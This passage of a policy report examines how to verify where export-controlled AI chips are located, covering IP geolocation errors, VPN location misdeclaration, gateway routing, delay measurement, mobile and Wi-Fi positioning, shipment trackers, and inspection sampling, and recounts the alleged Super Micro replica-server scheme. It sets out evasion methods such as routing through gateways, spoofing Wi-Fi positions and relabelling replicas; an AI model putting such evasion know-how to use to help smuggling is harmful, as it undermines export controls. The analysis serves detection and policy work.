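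Many of the files contain mistakes. In each week of the three-month study, 12 to 20% of the links did not work, and about one file in five broke the format rules. Two files from the same group of companies placed one block of 256 addresses in Singapore and in Sydney, and one of them also had a garbled entry that probably put the block in Hong Kong. The standards allow holders to sign their files cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed files. Desai, Yu and Thottungal Valapu (2025), in *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication*, judged that an earlier version of the signing scheme lacked key security features. A valid signature would show that the holder wrote the file, but not that the location in it is true.

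Compilers of the early databases used user data to fill gaps. If a user had both an old and a new type of address, a compiler could copy the location of the first to the second. APNIC Labs' *Where are you?* calls these early databases "little more than piecemeal guesswork". Of the five sources, only measurement does not depend on someone's description of where an address is. IPinfo, for example, times replies from more than 1,200 places around the world.

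### Accuracy when nobody is hiding

The databases used to be much worse. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) describes four addresses at a single network site. Two databases placed them in Australia, two sources in Singapore and one in Afghanistan. In 2011 Poese and colleagues compared databases with the records of a large European internet provider. They concluded that the databases could be called accurate at the country level "but certainly not city-level" (quoted in *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias*, 2019). *HLOC* (2017) used timing to check where databases placed routers, and disproved 44% of the locations in MaxMind's free database and about 12% of those in IP2Location's.

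The best recent test, *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026), compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries in February and March 2026. Some observations came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report their coordinates, and the rest came from speed tests at schools with known positions. Each database placed fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Many of the errors were between neighboring countries, such as Germany and France, but two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

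How accurately a database locates an IP address within a country depends on the type of network and the region. On fixed networks, the median error was 3 km for IP2Location, 8 km for IPinfo, 13 km for MaxMind and 16 km for DB-IP. On mobile networks, it was 179 to 207 km. The error exceeded 100 km for 9 to 20% of observations in Europe, 53 to 61% in Asia and 66 to 72% in Africa. One reason for large errors is that a database gives a whole range of addresses one location. Of the ranges that Nabi and colleagues could check, 32 to 40% were spread over more than 100 km.

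MaxMind publishes an "accuracy radius" with each location, but 51% of the observations were outside it. The radius, unlike the distance bound from delay measurement, therefore does not limit where the machine can be.

These results support using an IP lookup to claim that a chip is not in country X, but not to claim that it is at site Y, because even a 3 km error leaves many possible buildings.

Nabi and colleagues removed any address that appeared at more than one place, because such addresses probably belonged to shared gateways or VPNs. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a shared address has no single location. But a diverted chip may well be behind such an address, so the country-level error rate of under 1% does not apply to it.

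### VPN servers as a test of data-center addresses

Nabi and colleagues give no separate figure for data centers. The nearest substitute is a figure for VPN services, which route customers' traffic through servers in data centers and advertise the country where it exits. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, a study by IPinfo staff (Dowling, Martins and Donnini), examined about 150,000 exit addresses of 20 services. Widely used databases had the wrong country for roughly 8,000 of them, or about 5%, which is well above the rate for ordinary addresses. However, IPinfo sells a competing database, does not name the ones it criticizes, and chose to study an industry in which false locations are common.

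Seventeen of the 20 services had traffic that came out in a different country from the one they advertised. All five services that offered a location in the Bahamas sent that traffic through the United States. One of their servers answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, so it must be within about 40 km of the probe, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. No part of the Bahamas is that close to Miami. Two services offered a location in Mogadishu, Somalia, but used servers in Nice and London.

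The databases often repeated the false location because the VPN company had declared it in the registry or in a location file. In 736 cases where IPinfo's measured location differed from the one in other databases, the two locations were a median of about 3,100 km apart.

Academic researchers have found the same problem. Weinberg and colleagues estimated the locations of 2,269 proxy servers in 2018 and concluded that a third were definitely not in the advertised countries, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido checked 221 VPN addresses before using them in another experiment. IPinfo's database put 24 in a different country from the advertised one. Of the remaining 197, 24 failed a timing test that required a reply within a millisecond to a probe in the same city. That limit is strict, so some of the addresses that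 failed may have been in the right place.

VPN companies do this because a server in Miami is cheaper, more reliable and safer from local seizure than one in a country with few data centers. But anyone who holds a block of addresses can declare a false location in the same way, including the owner of a diverted chip.

### A server in one country, a gateway in another

A lookup can also give the wrong impression when every entry in the database is correct. Suppose that an export license requires a server to be in country B, but the server is in country A, 2,000 km away. The company has offices in both countries and a private line between them. The server contacts the verifier as follows:

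1. The server's AI chip signs a message with its built-in key. The server sends the message from its address on the company network, 10.0.0.5.
2. The private line carries the message to the company's gateway in country B.
3. The gateway replaces 10.0.0.5 with its own public address and sends the message on over the internet. It keeps a note of the change so that it can forward the reply.
4. The verifier receives the message, checks the signature and looks up the gateway's address. The database returns country B.

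The signature is valid and the gateway is in country B, but the chip is in country A. The check fails because the signature doesn't tie the location to the chip. It covers the content of the message, but the address is outside that content, where the network has to be able to change it. Signing the server's own address, 10.0.0.5, would not help either. Anyone may use addresses that begin with 10 on a private network, so many machines have that same address and no database can locate it.

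*Who Resolves Your DNS?* (2026), a study that traces internet traffic, counts a machine with a private address as being in its user's country. This is sensible for that study, but a verifier who did the same would be assuming what the check is supposed to establish.

The example is typical. Many companies send their traffic through a few central gateways to monitor and protect it, and mobile operators do the same with their customers' traffic. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) summarizes a meeting that the Internet Architecture Board held on these problems in December 2025. Participants pointed out that the location in a database could be that of the user, the point where traffic leaves a network, or other network equipment, or it could be the country whose law applies. Location files do not specify which.

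More accurate databases would not solve this problem, because a company that times replies from the gateway's address can confirm only that the gateway is in country B. Ider and Laurent (2025) make a similar point about cloud computing in *GeoFINDR*. A check from outside may reach only a proxy, so they run the timing test from inside the rented machine. If the chip itself has to sign a timed reply, the measured time includes the trip over the private line. For a chip 2,000 km beyond the gateway, the round trip over that line takes at least 20 milliseconds through fiber.

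A cluster with no internet connection sends the verifier no messages, so there is no address to look up.

### Honest errors

Addresses can also move between countries, because IPv4 addresses are scarce and companies sell and lease blocks of them. Beverly and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.1% of all IPv4 address space is on lease. If an internet provider in Asia sells a block to one in Europe, some databases may keep placing it in Asia for weeks or months, according to Iyengar and colleagues. A data center in Malaysia could therefore appear to be in China only because it bought its addresses from a Chinese company. A chip in China could also look compliant without anyone having tried to hide it.

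Such cases can be hard to settle even with the holder's help. Beverly and colleagues sent ten suspicious African blocks to IPXO, a large leasing platform, which asked its customers about them. IPXO corrected the entries for two blocks. The customer disputed the finding for two others, even after seeing further measurements, and the remaining six stayed unresolved.

An IP lookup can give the wrong location without any intent to deceive, because of stale records, addresses registered to a head office or central gateways. An evader can also cause a wrong result deliberately, by sending traffic through a gateway in the permitted country or declaring a false location for an address block. Using a gateway is easy and cheap, since VPN services already sell exits in dozens of countries. The lookup result does not show whether an error is deliberate, so a verifier has to ask for evidence from outside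 the database, such as the contract for the address block, a network diagram or a signed reply to a timed challenge. An honest operator can usually provide these, though the IPXO case suggests that it may take time.

An honest error can make the lookup return any country, including a forbidden one, but a careful smuggler will make sure it returns the declared country. A mismatch is therefore more likely to come from an honest error or a careless smuggler than from a careful one, and a match is weak evidence that the chip is where it should be.

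### A mismatch as a warning sign

Lookups are most useful for catching diversion by people who have not tried to hide it. They need no new hardware and work on chips already sold, as long as the chips' servers contact the verifier. A seller that provides software updates or remote support already receives the IP address of each machine that requests them. At almost no cost, it can compare the country where each address is registered with the country on the export paperwork.

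Suppose a seller checks 1,000 customer sites, and ten of them have moved their chips to another country without disguising the traffic. The lookup flags all ten. If it also returns the wrong country for 1% of the other 990 sites, it flags about ten honest customers too, so about half of the 20 flags are correct. This is a good result for such an inexpensive check, and it leaves investigators with 20 sites to examine instead of 1,000. A larger share of the flags would be correct if the seller looked only for addresses in forbidden countries, because most of the lookup's errors would name other countries. But if another ten sites had moved their chips and sent their traffic through gateways in the declared country, the lookup would flag none of them.

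Two additions make the check harder to evade. Database companies label many addresses as belonging to VPNs or proxies, and the seller can flag these because a data center has little reason to contact it through a consumer VPN. The seller can also record which networks a group of chips uses over time, and ask why if the group suddenly switches to another company's network, even in the same country. Neither addition would catch an evader who used a private gateway from the start.

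The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, recommended in 2021 that virtual-currency companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) presents this as a precedent for AI chips. GeoComply sells location checks and stands to gain from a mandate, and it published the paper with an advocacy group that supports the bill. The precedent also comes from financial sanctions rather than BIS's export controls. A bank can refuse a transaction when an IP address looks suspicious, but a chip seller sees the address only after the chip has shipped.

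GeoComply recommends that the government locate chips by measuring network delay rather than relying on IP address lookups. It calls delay measurement "uniquely resilient", though a stolen chip key or a compromised landmark server could still defeat it.

### Why researchers turned to timing

Participants in the Internet Architecture Board's workshop concluded that IP geolocation "cannot be relied on for security properties", though people use it for security anyway. Computer scientists had reached a similar view more than a decade earlier, mainly because users of online gambling and video services wanted to appear to be somewhere else. *CPV*, a 2015 paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, notes that proxies and VPNs defeat lookup tables, and its method, Client Presence Verification, does not use the IP address.

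When a user claims to be at a certain place, the system picks three servers that form a triangle around that place. It estimates the delays between the user and each server, and between each pair of servers, and treats these delays as lengths. The user and each pair of servers form a smaller triangle. The areas of these three smaller triangles add up to the area of the large one if the user is inside it, and to more if the user is outside. Real delays are irregular, so the system allows some error, repeats the test and accepts the claim only if enough attempts succeed.

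A VPN exit inside the triangle does not help the user much, because messages still travel to the user's real location and back. Adding more delay usually makes the smaller triangles larger or distorts them so badly that the test fails. In trials with machines in the United States and Canada, the system rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) in which the user was more than 200 km from the claimed place.

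The smallest area that Abdou and colleagues could verify was about the size of a circle with a 400 km radius. This is much coarser than the few kilometers that a good database achieves on a fixed network. They accepted the lower precision because their method tests the device that replies, regardless of where its address appears to be.

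## Can mobile networks and Wi-Fi locate a chip or its shipment?

A radio signal, unlike an IP address, depends on physical distance, because it travels at a known speed and fades along the way. Mobile networks and Wi-Fi services use this to locate phones, indoors and outdoors, often to within a few hundred meters or less. Data-center AI chips have no mobile or Wi-Fi radio, so someone would have to add one. The network would then locate the radio, not the chip itself.

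### From the nearest mast to a position

To locate a phone, a mobile operator starts with the serving cell, the area covered by the antenna the phone is using. The operator knows where its antennas are, so the serving cell alone places the phone within a few hundred meters in a dense city or several kilometers in the countryside.

Signal strength narrows down the location. A phone regularly measures the signals of nearby masts so that the network can switch it to a better one. In open air, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, so these readings give a rough distance to each mast. IAPS puts the precision at about 50 to 500 m in most urban areas. But walls also weaken signals. A wall that blocks 20 dB has the same effect as moving ten times as far away in open air, so a radio inside a data center can seem much farther from a mast than it is.

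Timing is less sensitive to walls. In LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, signals from different phones must reach the mast in step with each other, so distant phones have to transmit earlier than near ones. The mast measures how late a phone's signal arrives and tells the phone how much earlier to send. This correction, called the timing advance, comes in steps of about 0.52 microseconds. It covers the trip in both directions, because the phone sets its clock by a signal that has already traveled from the mast. Each step therefore corresponds to

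300 m per microsecond × 0.52 microseconds / 2 ≈ 78 m

of distance. A timing advance of 26 steps puts the phone about 2 km from the mast, somewhere on a ring. The direction the antenna faces usually cuts the ring down to an arc, and the signal strengths of other masts show which part of the arc is most likely.

### Who takes the measurement?

For a verifier, it matters whether a reading comes from the operator or from the device, because the chip's owner controls the device.

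| Reading | Who takes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cell | The operator | The radio is within range of a particular mast |
| Timing advance | The operator | Its distance from that mast, in steps of 78 m |
| Strength of nearby masts | Usually the device | Its rough distance from each mast |
| Nearby Wi-Fi access points | The device | Which recorded places it claims to be near |

An app that reads mast identifiers from a phone and sends them to a server relays the device's own report, even though the identifiers came from the network. The owner can alter that report before it reaches the server, but would need access to the mobile operator's systems or help from its staff to alter the operator's records.

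Timing advance is the closest thing in a mobile network to delay measurement. LTE's scale ends at 1,282 steps, or about 100 km, which limits the length of relay an unmodified radio can work through. A satellite receiver has no such limit. But a mast's timing signals are predictable, unlike the fresh challenge a landmark server sends each time, so a modified radio could in principle transmit too early and seem closer to the mast than it is.

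### Which operators could a foreign verifier rely on?

To confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, BIS could ask a Malaysian mobile operator which cell is serving the radio attached to the chip. The operator would need a legal basis to answer, such as the subscriber's consent, and BIS would have to trust the operator and everyone who can edit its records. BIS could hardly rely on China's main operators, which are state-owned, but it would not need them, because an accurate record from Malaysia would be enough to place the radio outside China.

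Roaming can reduce reliance on the local operator. If an operator that BIS trusts issues the SIM card, the radio connects to a local network as a visitor, and that network has to check the SIM with the operator that issued it. The issuing operator then learns which network the radio is using. This normally reveals the country, which is enough for the weakest location claim. Some countries restrict how long a foreign SIM may roam, so this would not work everywhere.

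IAPS notes that attackers have long exploited SS7 and Diameter, the two signaling systems that operators use to exchange information with each other. An operator's record is still better evidence than a report from the owner's device, but it has no equivalent of the chip's signature on a timed challenge.

### Looking up the neighbors

Wi-Fi positioning needs no help from an operator. Each Wi-Fi access point broadcasts a 48-bit identifier, and Apple and Google maintain databases of where these identifiers are. Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, explain how the databases work:

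1. A phone that already has a position, from satellites or masts, periodically reports it along with the access points nearby and their signal strengths.
2. Once enough phones have reported an access point for long enough, the company records an estimated place for it.
3. A device that needs a position sends in the identifiers that its radio is picking up.
4. Google's service calculates the device's position and returns it, provided the list has at least two access points. Apple's service returns the recorded place of each access point, and the device does the calculation.

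An access point's signal usually reaches only tens of meters indoors, so a genuine match can often identify the building. That would be precise enough to support a claim that a chip is at site Y.

Rye and Levin collected the locations of more than 2 billion Wi-Fi access points from Apple's database over a year, and could follow devices moving in and out of Ukraine and Gaza. Coverage depends on phones passing by, so in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore it is more likely to be missing at an isolated data-center campus than in a city.

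Chips are harder to locate this way in China. Most of Google's services are unavailable there, and Android phones sold in China normally come without them, so Google's database probably has far fewer recent entries there. Chinese map companies have their own location services, but a US verifier would have little reason to trust them. Poor coverage in China is more of a problem for an investigator trying to find a missing chip than for an honest owner, who could still show that a chip is in Malaysia.

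### A list that anyone can write

The main weakness is that the databases do not check whether a device is near the access points it lists. Rye and Levin found that Apple's service would answer a single request, sent from one continent, about access points on two others. An owner who controls the software can therefore submit a list of access points from another place.

As with a satellite fix, a chip could sign a position report that was calculated from false signals. Wi-Fi access points broadcast their identifiers without encryption or authentication. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, produced false positions for less than $50, and they consider positioning from mobile masts a potential weak point too. IAPS cites an earlier demonstration that cost under $120. The databases can also be manipulated.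 Rye and Levin describe a 2009 study in which researchers got false entries into one.

Liu and Papadimitratos propose checking whether positions from satellites, mobile masts, Wi-Fi and motion sensors disagree. In their tests, this improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over other methods. But like the SPREE receiver, the defense needs some genuine signals to get through, and a data center's owner can block them all.

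The same databases could also help locate a server that contains a small Wi-Fi access point. Strangers' phones might detect the access point and report its position, and a verifier could then look up its identifier. Rye and Levin used this principle to follow portable routers without their owners' cooperation. The chip's owner would not control the phones that report the position, but could switch the access point off or leave it behind in the permitted country. Also, few strangers carry phones past the racks of a data center.

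### Getting a signal into the data hall

A mobile connection requires a modem, an antenna and a subscription, while Wi-Fi positioning requires a radio, an antenna and some way to reach the database. According to IAPS, such methods typically require adding at least an antenna to the chip itself. Putting a radio module on the server board would be easier, and one module could serve all the chips in the server. With eight chips per server, a hall of 4,000 chips would need 500 modules and, for mobile positioning, 500 subscriptions. Buyers may also object to having a radio they do not control in their servers.

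Mobile signals are easier to receive than satellite signals. A phone with a reasonable signal receives about a trillionth of a watt, several thousand times the power of a GPS signal on the ground. The mobile signal can therefore lose another 30 to 40 dB and still be as strong as a GPS signal under open sky. A metal server case, a steel rack and a shielded room can together cause that much loss, and IAPS expects radio noise in data centers to make mobile positioning difficult.

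Some buildings have indoor antennas that repeat the mobile signal so that staff can use their phones. These would help the modems too, but the owner controls the cables between the indoor antennas and the outside. The extra distance through the cables also increases the timing advance, so a modem may seem somewhat farther from the mast than the building is.

### The modem can stay behind

Even a perfect reading from an honest operator locates only a modem. The network identifies the subscription by checking a secret key in the SIM card, and the modem has its own number, the IMEI. IAPS describes how operators refuse to connect phones whose IMEI is on a blocklist of stolen phones. A regulator could keep a similar list for chip modems, but neither the SIM nor the IMEI identifies the AI chip.

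If the modem is a removable module, an owner can leave it running in Malaysia and move the server to China. Soldering it to the board makes this harder, but a technician with the right equipment could still remove it. Requiring the chip to send a signed message through the modem doesn't solve the problem, because a chip in China could send the message to the modem in Malaysia over the internet.

The modem would have to time the chip's reply. It could send the chip a fresh challenge over a cable and accept a signed answer only if it came back too quickly to have taken a long detour. If the chip took one millisecond to sign and the modem allowed exactly that long, a device that signed faster could use the time saved to reply over fiber from up to 100 km away. This is delay measurement over a very short distance, with the modem acting as a landmark server inside the building. It could be more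 precise than a test over the internet, but the verifier would have to trust a modem on the owner's premises.

### Tags that need a reader nearby

Radio tags of the kind used in passports and contactless cards are much cheaper than modems. Many have no battery and draw their power from the reader's signal, so they work even when the chip is switched off. Their range varies by type from about 1 cm to 100 m, according to IAPS. A reader can count tagged servers as they pass through a door, which makes inventories faster.

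A tag shows only that it is near a reader. The verifier also needs to know where the reader is and whether the tag is still attached to the right chip. IAPS rejects such tags for location verification because someone would have to install readers at each data center in advance, and the readers would need a secure way to prove their readings. Metal surfaces also interfere with many tags. Tags could still help a company track its own stock, or help an inspector who brings a reader and checks some of the serial numbers by eye.

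### Trackers hidden in shipments

Delay measurement cannot locate an unpowered chip in transit, but a battery-powered tracker in the box can report the box's location. The tracker typically contains a satellite receiver, which has the weaknesses already described, and a mobile modem. The modem sends the position and can estimate it from nearby masts when there is no satellite signal.

US authorities have secretly put such trackers in shipments of AI servers. The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, a Reuters report from August 2025, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large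 trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

BIS is typically involved, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. Agents may install a tracker with administrative approval or with a warrant from a judge. A warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial. If the manufacturer is not a suspect, agents may or may not tell it about the tracker. Dell said that it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Reason (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

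The technique dates back to at least 1985, when the US Customs Service intercepted a crate of export-controlled Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and, with a search warrant, put a tracker in it.

It is unclear how well trackers work for chips. Reuters could not determine how often authorities had used them in chip cases, and The Citizen's text describes no shipment that a tracker followed all the way to China. In January 2025, Reuters reported that the United States had traced organized chip smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but it was unclear whether trackers had helped.

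Smugglers know about trackers. Two resellers in China said they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and a third person had seen images and videos of resellers removing them. An affidavit in a US criminal case from August 2025 quotes a message telling one of the defendants to check a set of servers for a tracker and to "look for it carefully".

Such searches can greatly reduce the value of trackers. Suppose authorities hid a tracker in one shipment in 20, at random, and a smuggling ring received 20 shipments. The chance of at least one tracker would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the ring found and removed four out of five trackers before moving the goods, the chance that at least one remained would fall to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Authorities do better than this by choosing shipments they already suspect, but they first need grounds for suspicion. Finding a tracker also warns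 smugglers that someone is investigating.

### What commercial tracking is for

Commercial shippers use trackers mainly against theft, and theft of AI hardware has become a serious problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that Overhaul, a supply-chain risk company, has counted more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment cargo. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts one 2026 theft in Reno at $38 million.

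Thieves also interfere with trackers. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) describes one of the largest recent thefts, in which the thieves falsified the tracking coordinates. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns against over-reliance on GPS, also cites a 2020 Mexican government estimate that thieves used some form of GPS interference device in 85% of cargo thefts.

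Trackers work better against theft than against diversion. When a truck disappears, the buyer and the seller both want it back, and the thieves have to find the tracker quickly. In a diversion scheme, the buyer is often the smuggler and can take its time opening the boxes in its own warehouse. Diversion is also the larger problem. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, more than 16 times Overhaul's total for theft.

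That case appears in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, from June 2026. It reports on a letter to congressional leaders from six companies that NBC News describes as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technologies. The companies backed the Chip Security Act and argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. They would probably profit from a mandate.

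The companies did not ask Congress to require a tracker in every box. One of them, GeoComply, favors delay measurement, which begins only after delivery.

### When the box is empty

A tracker's reports become less useful once the shipment arrives, partly because its battery limits how many it can send. A battery with enough energy for 1,000 reports would last about six weeks at one report an hour, or almost three years at one a day. But a day between reports is long enough to unpack a server and put it on a plane. Metal containers and gaps in mobile coverage can also interrupt the reports, so missing reports don't prove tampering.

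The larger problem is keeping the tracker with the chips, because it reports the location of whatever it is attached to. If a tracker shipped to Malaysia reports from Shenzhen, investigators have a strong lead, since a smuggler has no reason to fake that location. If it reports from the declared address in Malaysia, they know only that the tracker arrived. A tracker hidden inside the server is harder to separate from the chips than one on the box, but the server's metal case weakens its signal, and a technician may find it when installing the machine.

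Some chips are diverted only after a genuine delivery. GeoComply cites a December 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used thousands of banned Nvidia chips. According to that report, the chips were first installed in data centers in other countries, and the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after it passed inspection. A tracker in the original packaging would have recorded a correct delivery.

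A seller could use a tracker during shipping and measure network delay after delivery. The tracker would confirm that the boxes had reached the declared address, and the chips would then have to answer a landmark server by an agreed date. If they had not answered several weeks after delivery, the seller would have a reason to ask where they were.

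## What can an on-site inspection establish?

An on-site inspection is the most direct way to show that a particular chip is at a particular site. An inspector can open a box and read the serial number inside, while a tracker shows only where the box is. Inspection also works for chips that sit unpowered in a warehouse, which delay measurement cannot locate. However, inspectors see only some of the chips, only on the day of the visit, and in a building that someone else controls.

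### From the paperwork to the report

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection in four steps:

1. Before the visit, the company sends in its export license, the buyer's statement of what it will use the chips for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors.
2. At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the number reported to BIS and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They also look through the site's own inventory database.
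3. They photograph the equipment, using a camera that records the time and place, and save screenshots of the matching inventory records.
4. They write a report that lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use it when it decides whether to visit again or renew a license.

US rules on export records do not require buyers to keep the inventory logs that such a list depends on, except for foreign data centers approved in advance under a BIS program. Those data centers must keep the logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to other buyers.

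An inspector without a list can still catch obvious discrepancies. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and its only data center has room for 2,000, the company needs to explain where the other 8,000 are.

### Who may inspect, and on what authority

BIS calls its own inspections end-use checks. A pre-license check takes place before shipment and tests whether the buyer is reliable. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

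BIS officers work from US embassies and consulates. To enter a foreign warehouse, they need the owner's consent and often the host government's too. BIS can, however, threaten the company's future supply. It can make access a condition of a license, and it can put a company it fails to verify on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder. It added 18 entities to that list in April 2025, Export Compliance Daily reported. In September 2025 it added 32 entities to the stricter Entity List, whose members can receive controlled goods only under license. Evading end-use checks was among the reasons BIS gave, according to Export Compliance Daily.

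US law also applies to foreign companies that resell American chips. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Justice Department and usually an extradition.

An exporter can include a right to inspect in its sales contract, and it knows its own equipment better than officials do. But it may have no contract with the company that ends up with the chips, and its sales staff have little incentive to find a violation that would lose them a large customer.

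Avellar and Grunewald would also let independent auditors inspect on behalf of BIS. BIS would have to accredit these auditors, and no such accreditation exists yet. Using them could provide many more inspectors than BIS can hire, but auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they inspect chooses and pays them.

### BIS's officers and their workload

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 took place before shipment. The figures cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips.

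Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2025 according to a bill summarized on congress.wiki, or 12 according to Axios (2025). They therefore averaged about 135 to 147 checks each that year, or more than one every two working days.

The number of officers has since doubled. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas in July 2026, and asked for money to raise that number to 65. The whole enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669. He said the unit's current resources were "spread too thin" and its staff had more leads than they could follow up.

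More officers would not fix every weakness in the checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found problems with how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, documented the results and followed up on violations. BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed checks on firearms exports. BIS leaves some of these checks to staff of the International Trade Administration, an agency that mainly promotes American exports, and GAO found that BIS could not be sure those staff were qualified and impartial. Neither review dealt with AI chips, but BIS uses end-use checks for those too.

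### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

Checking every chip in a large data center would take weeks, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on the list is missing. A chip picked at random from the list is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such picks all turn out to be present with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

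*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of checks an inspector needs:

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs to make about 3/*f* random checks, where *f* is the fraction of chips missing. This number hardly depends on the size of the site. If a tenth of the chips are gone, 29 checks are enough in a hall of 4,000 chips or on a campus of 100,000. But a small share of a large site can be a lot of hardware. On the campus, an inspector who made 299 checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of 1,000 chips, or 1%, but would probably miss the diversion of 100.

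The formula overestimates the number of checks needed at small sites because it assumes the same chip can be picked twice. If a 100-chip site is missing one chip, 95 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the loss, but the formula gives 299. The error shrinks as the site grows. If a 4,000-chip site is missing 40 chips, the formula still gives 299, and the exact number is 288.

A more common mistake would be to count each chip as a separate check when the owner has removed whole servers. An inspector who opens 38 servers with eight chips each reads 304 serial numbers, but makes only 38 independent checks if chips leave the site eight at a time. With 1% of the chips missing, the chance of finding a gap is then about 32%, whereas 304 independent checks would probably find one.

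Time is the other constraint. At five minutes per chip, checking 29 chips takes about two and a half hours, and checking 299 takes 25 hours, or roughly three working days. The officers abroad averaged less than two working days per inspection in 2025, including travel and paperwork. In that time, they can check enough chips to detect the loss of a tenth of a shipment, but seldom enough to detect the loss of a hundredth.

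These numbers hold only if the list is complete, the host cannot predict which chips will be sampled, and the inspector can tell whether each chip is the one on the list.

If the host writes the list of chips, it can leave off the diverted ones. Every chip on the list will then be present, and no number of checks will find one missing. The inspector therefore needs serial numbers from the seller or from BIS, and has to trace any later resales.

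If the host learns a week ahead which 29 chips the inspectors will ask to see, it has to bring back at most 29 to pass, even if thousands are missing. Inspectors can prevent this by drawing the sample after they arrive. They also need access to every chip they draw, because a sample limited to the racks that staff find convenient to open is not random.

A criminal case from 2026 concerns the remaining assumption, that inspectors can recognize the chips.

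### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

The three defendants in the $2.5 billion case of March 2026 were all associated with the server maker Super Micro, which is not itself a defendant: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The details below are the prosecutors' account.

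A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, supposedly for its own use, and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers was shipped this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The orders drew attention inside Super Micro, and its compliance staff paused shipments and began audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports these details in its summary of the indictment.

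For a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with replicas that looked like Super Micro servers but did not work. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes from Sun's alleged plans for about 100 workers, with forklifts, meals and a shuttle bus. Sun later reported that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. During the audit, one of the auditors was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense. Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers instead, according to KEYT.

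In December 2025 a BIS officer visited for a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say Sun and a broker prepared some of the same replicas for this visit and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

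If all the servers in a warehouse are replicas, *f* is 1, and a single reliable check is certain to expose the fraud. But a check that consists of reading a sticker will pass a replica with the right sticker, and so will the next 2,106. If *d* is the chance that a check recognizes a replica, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

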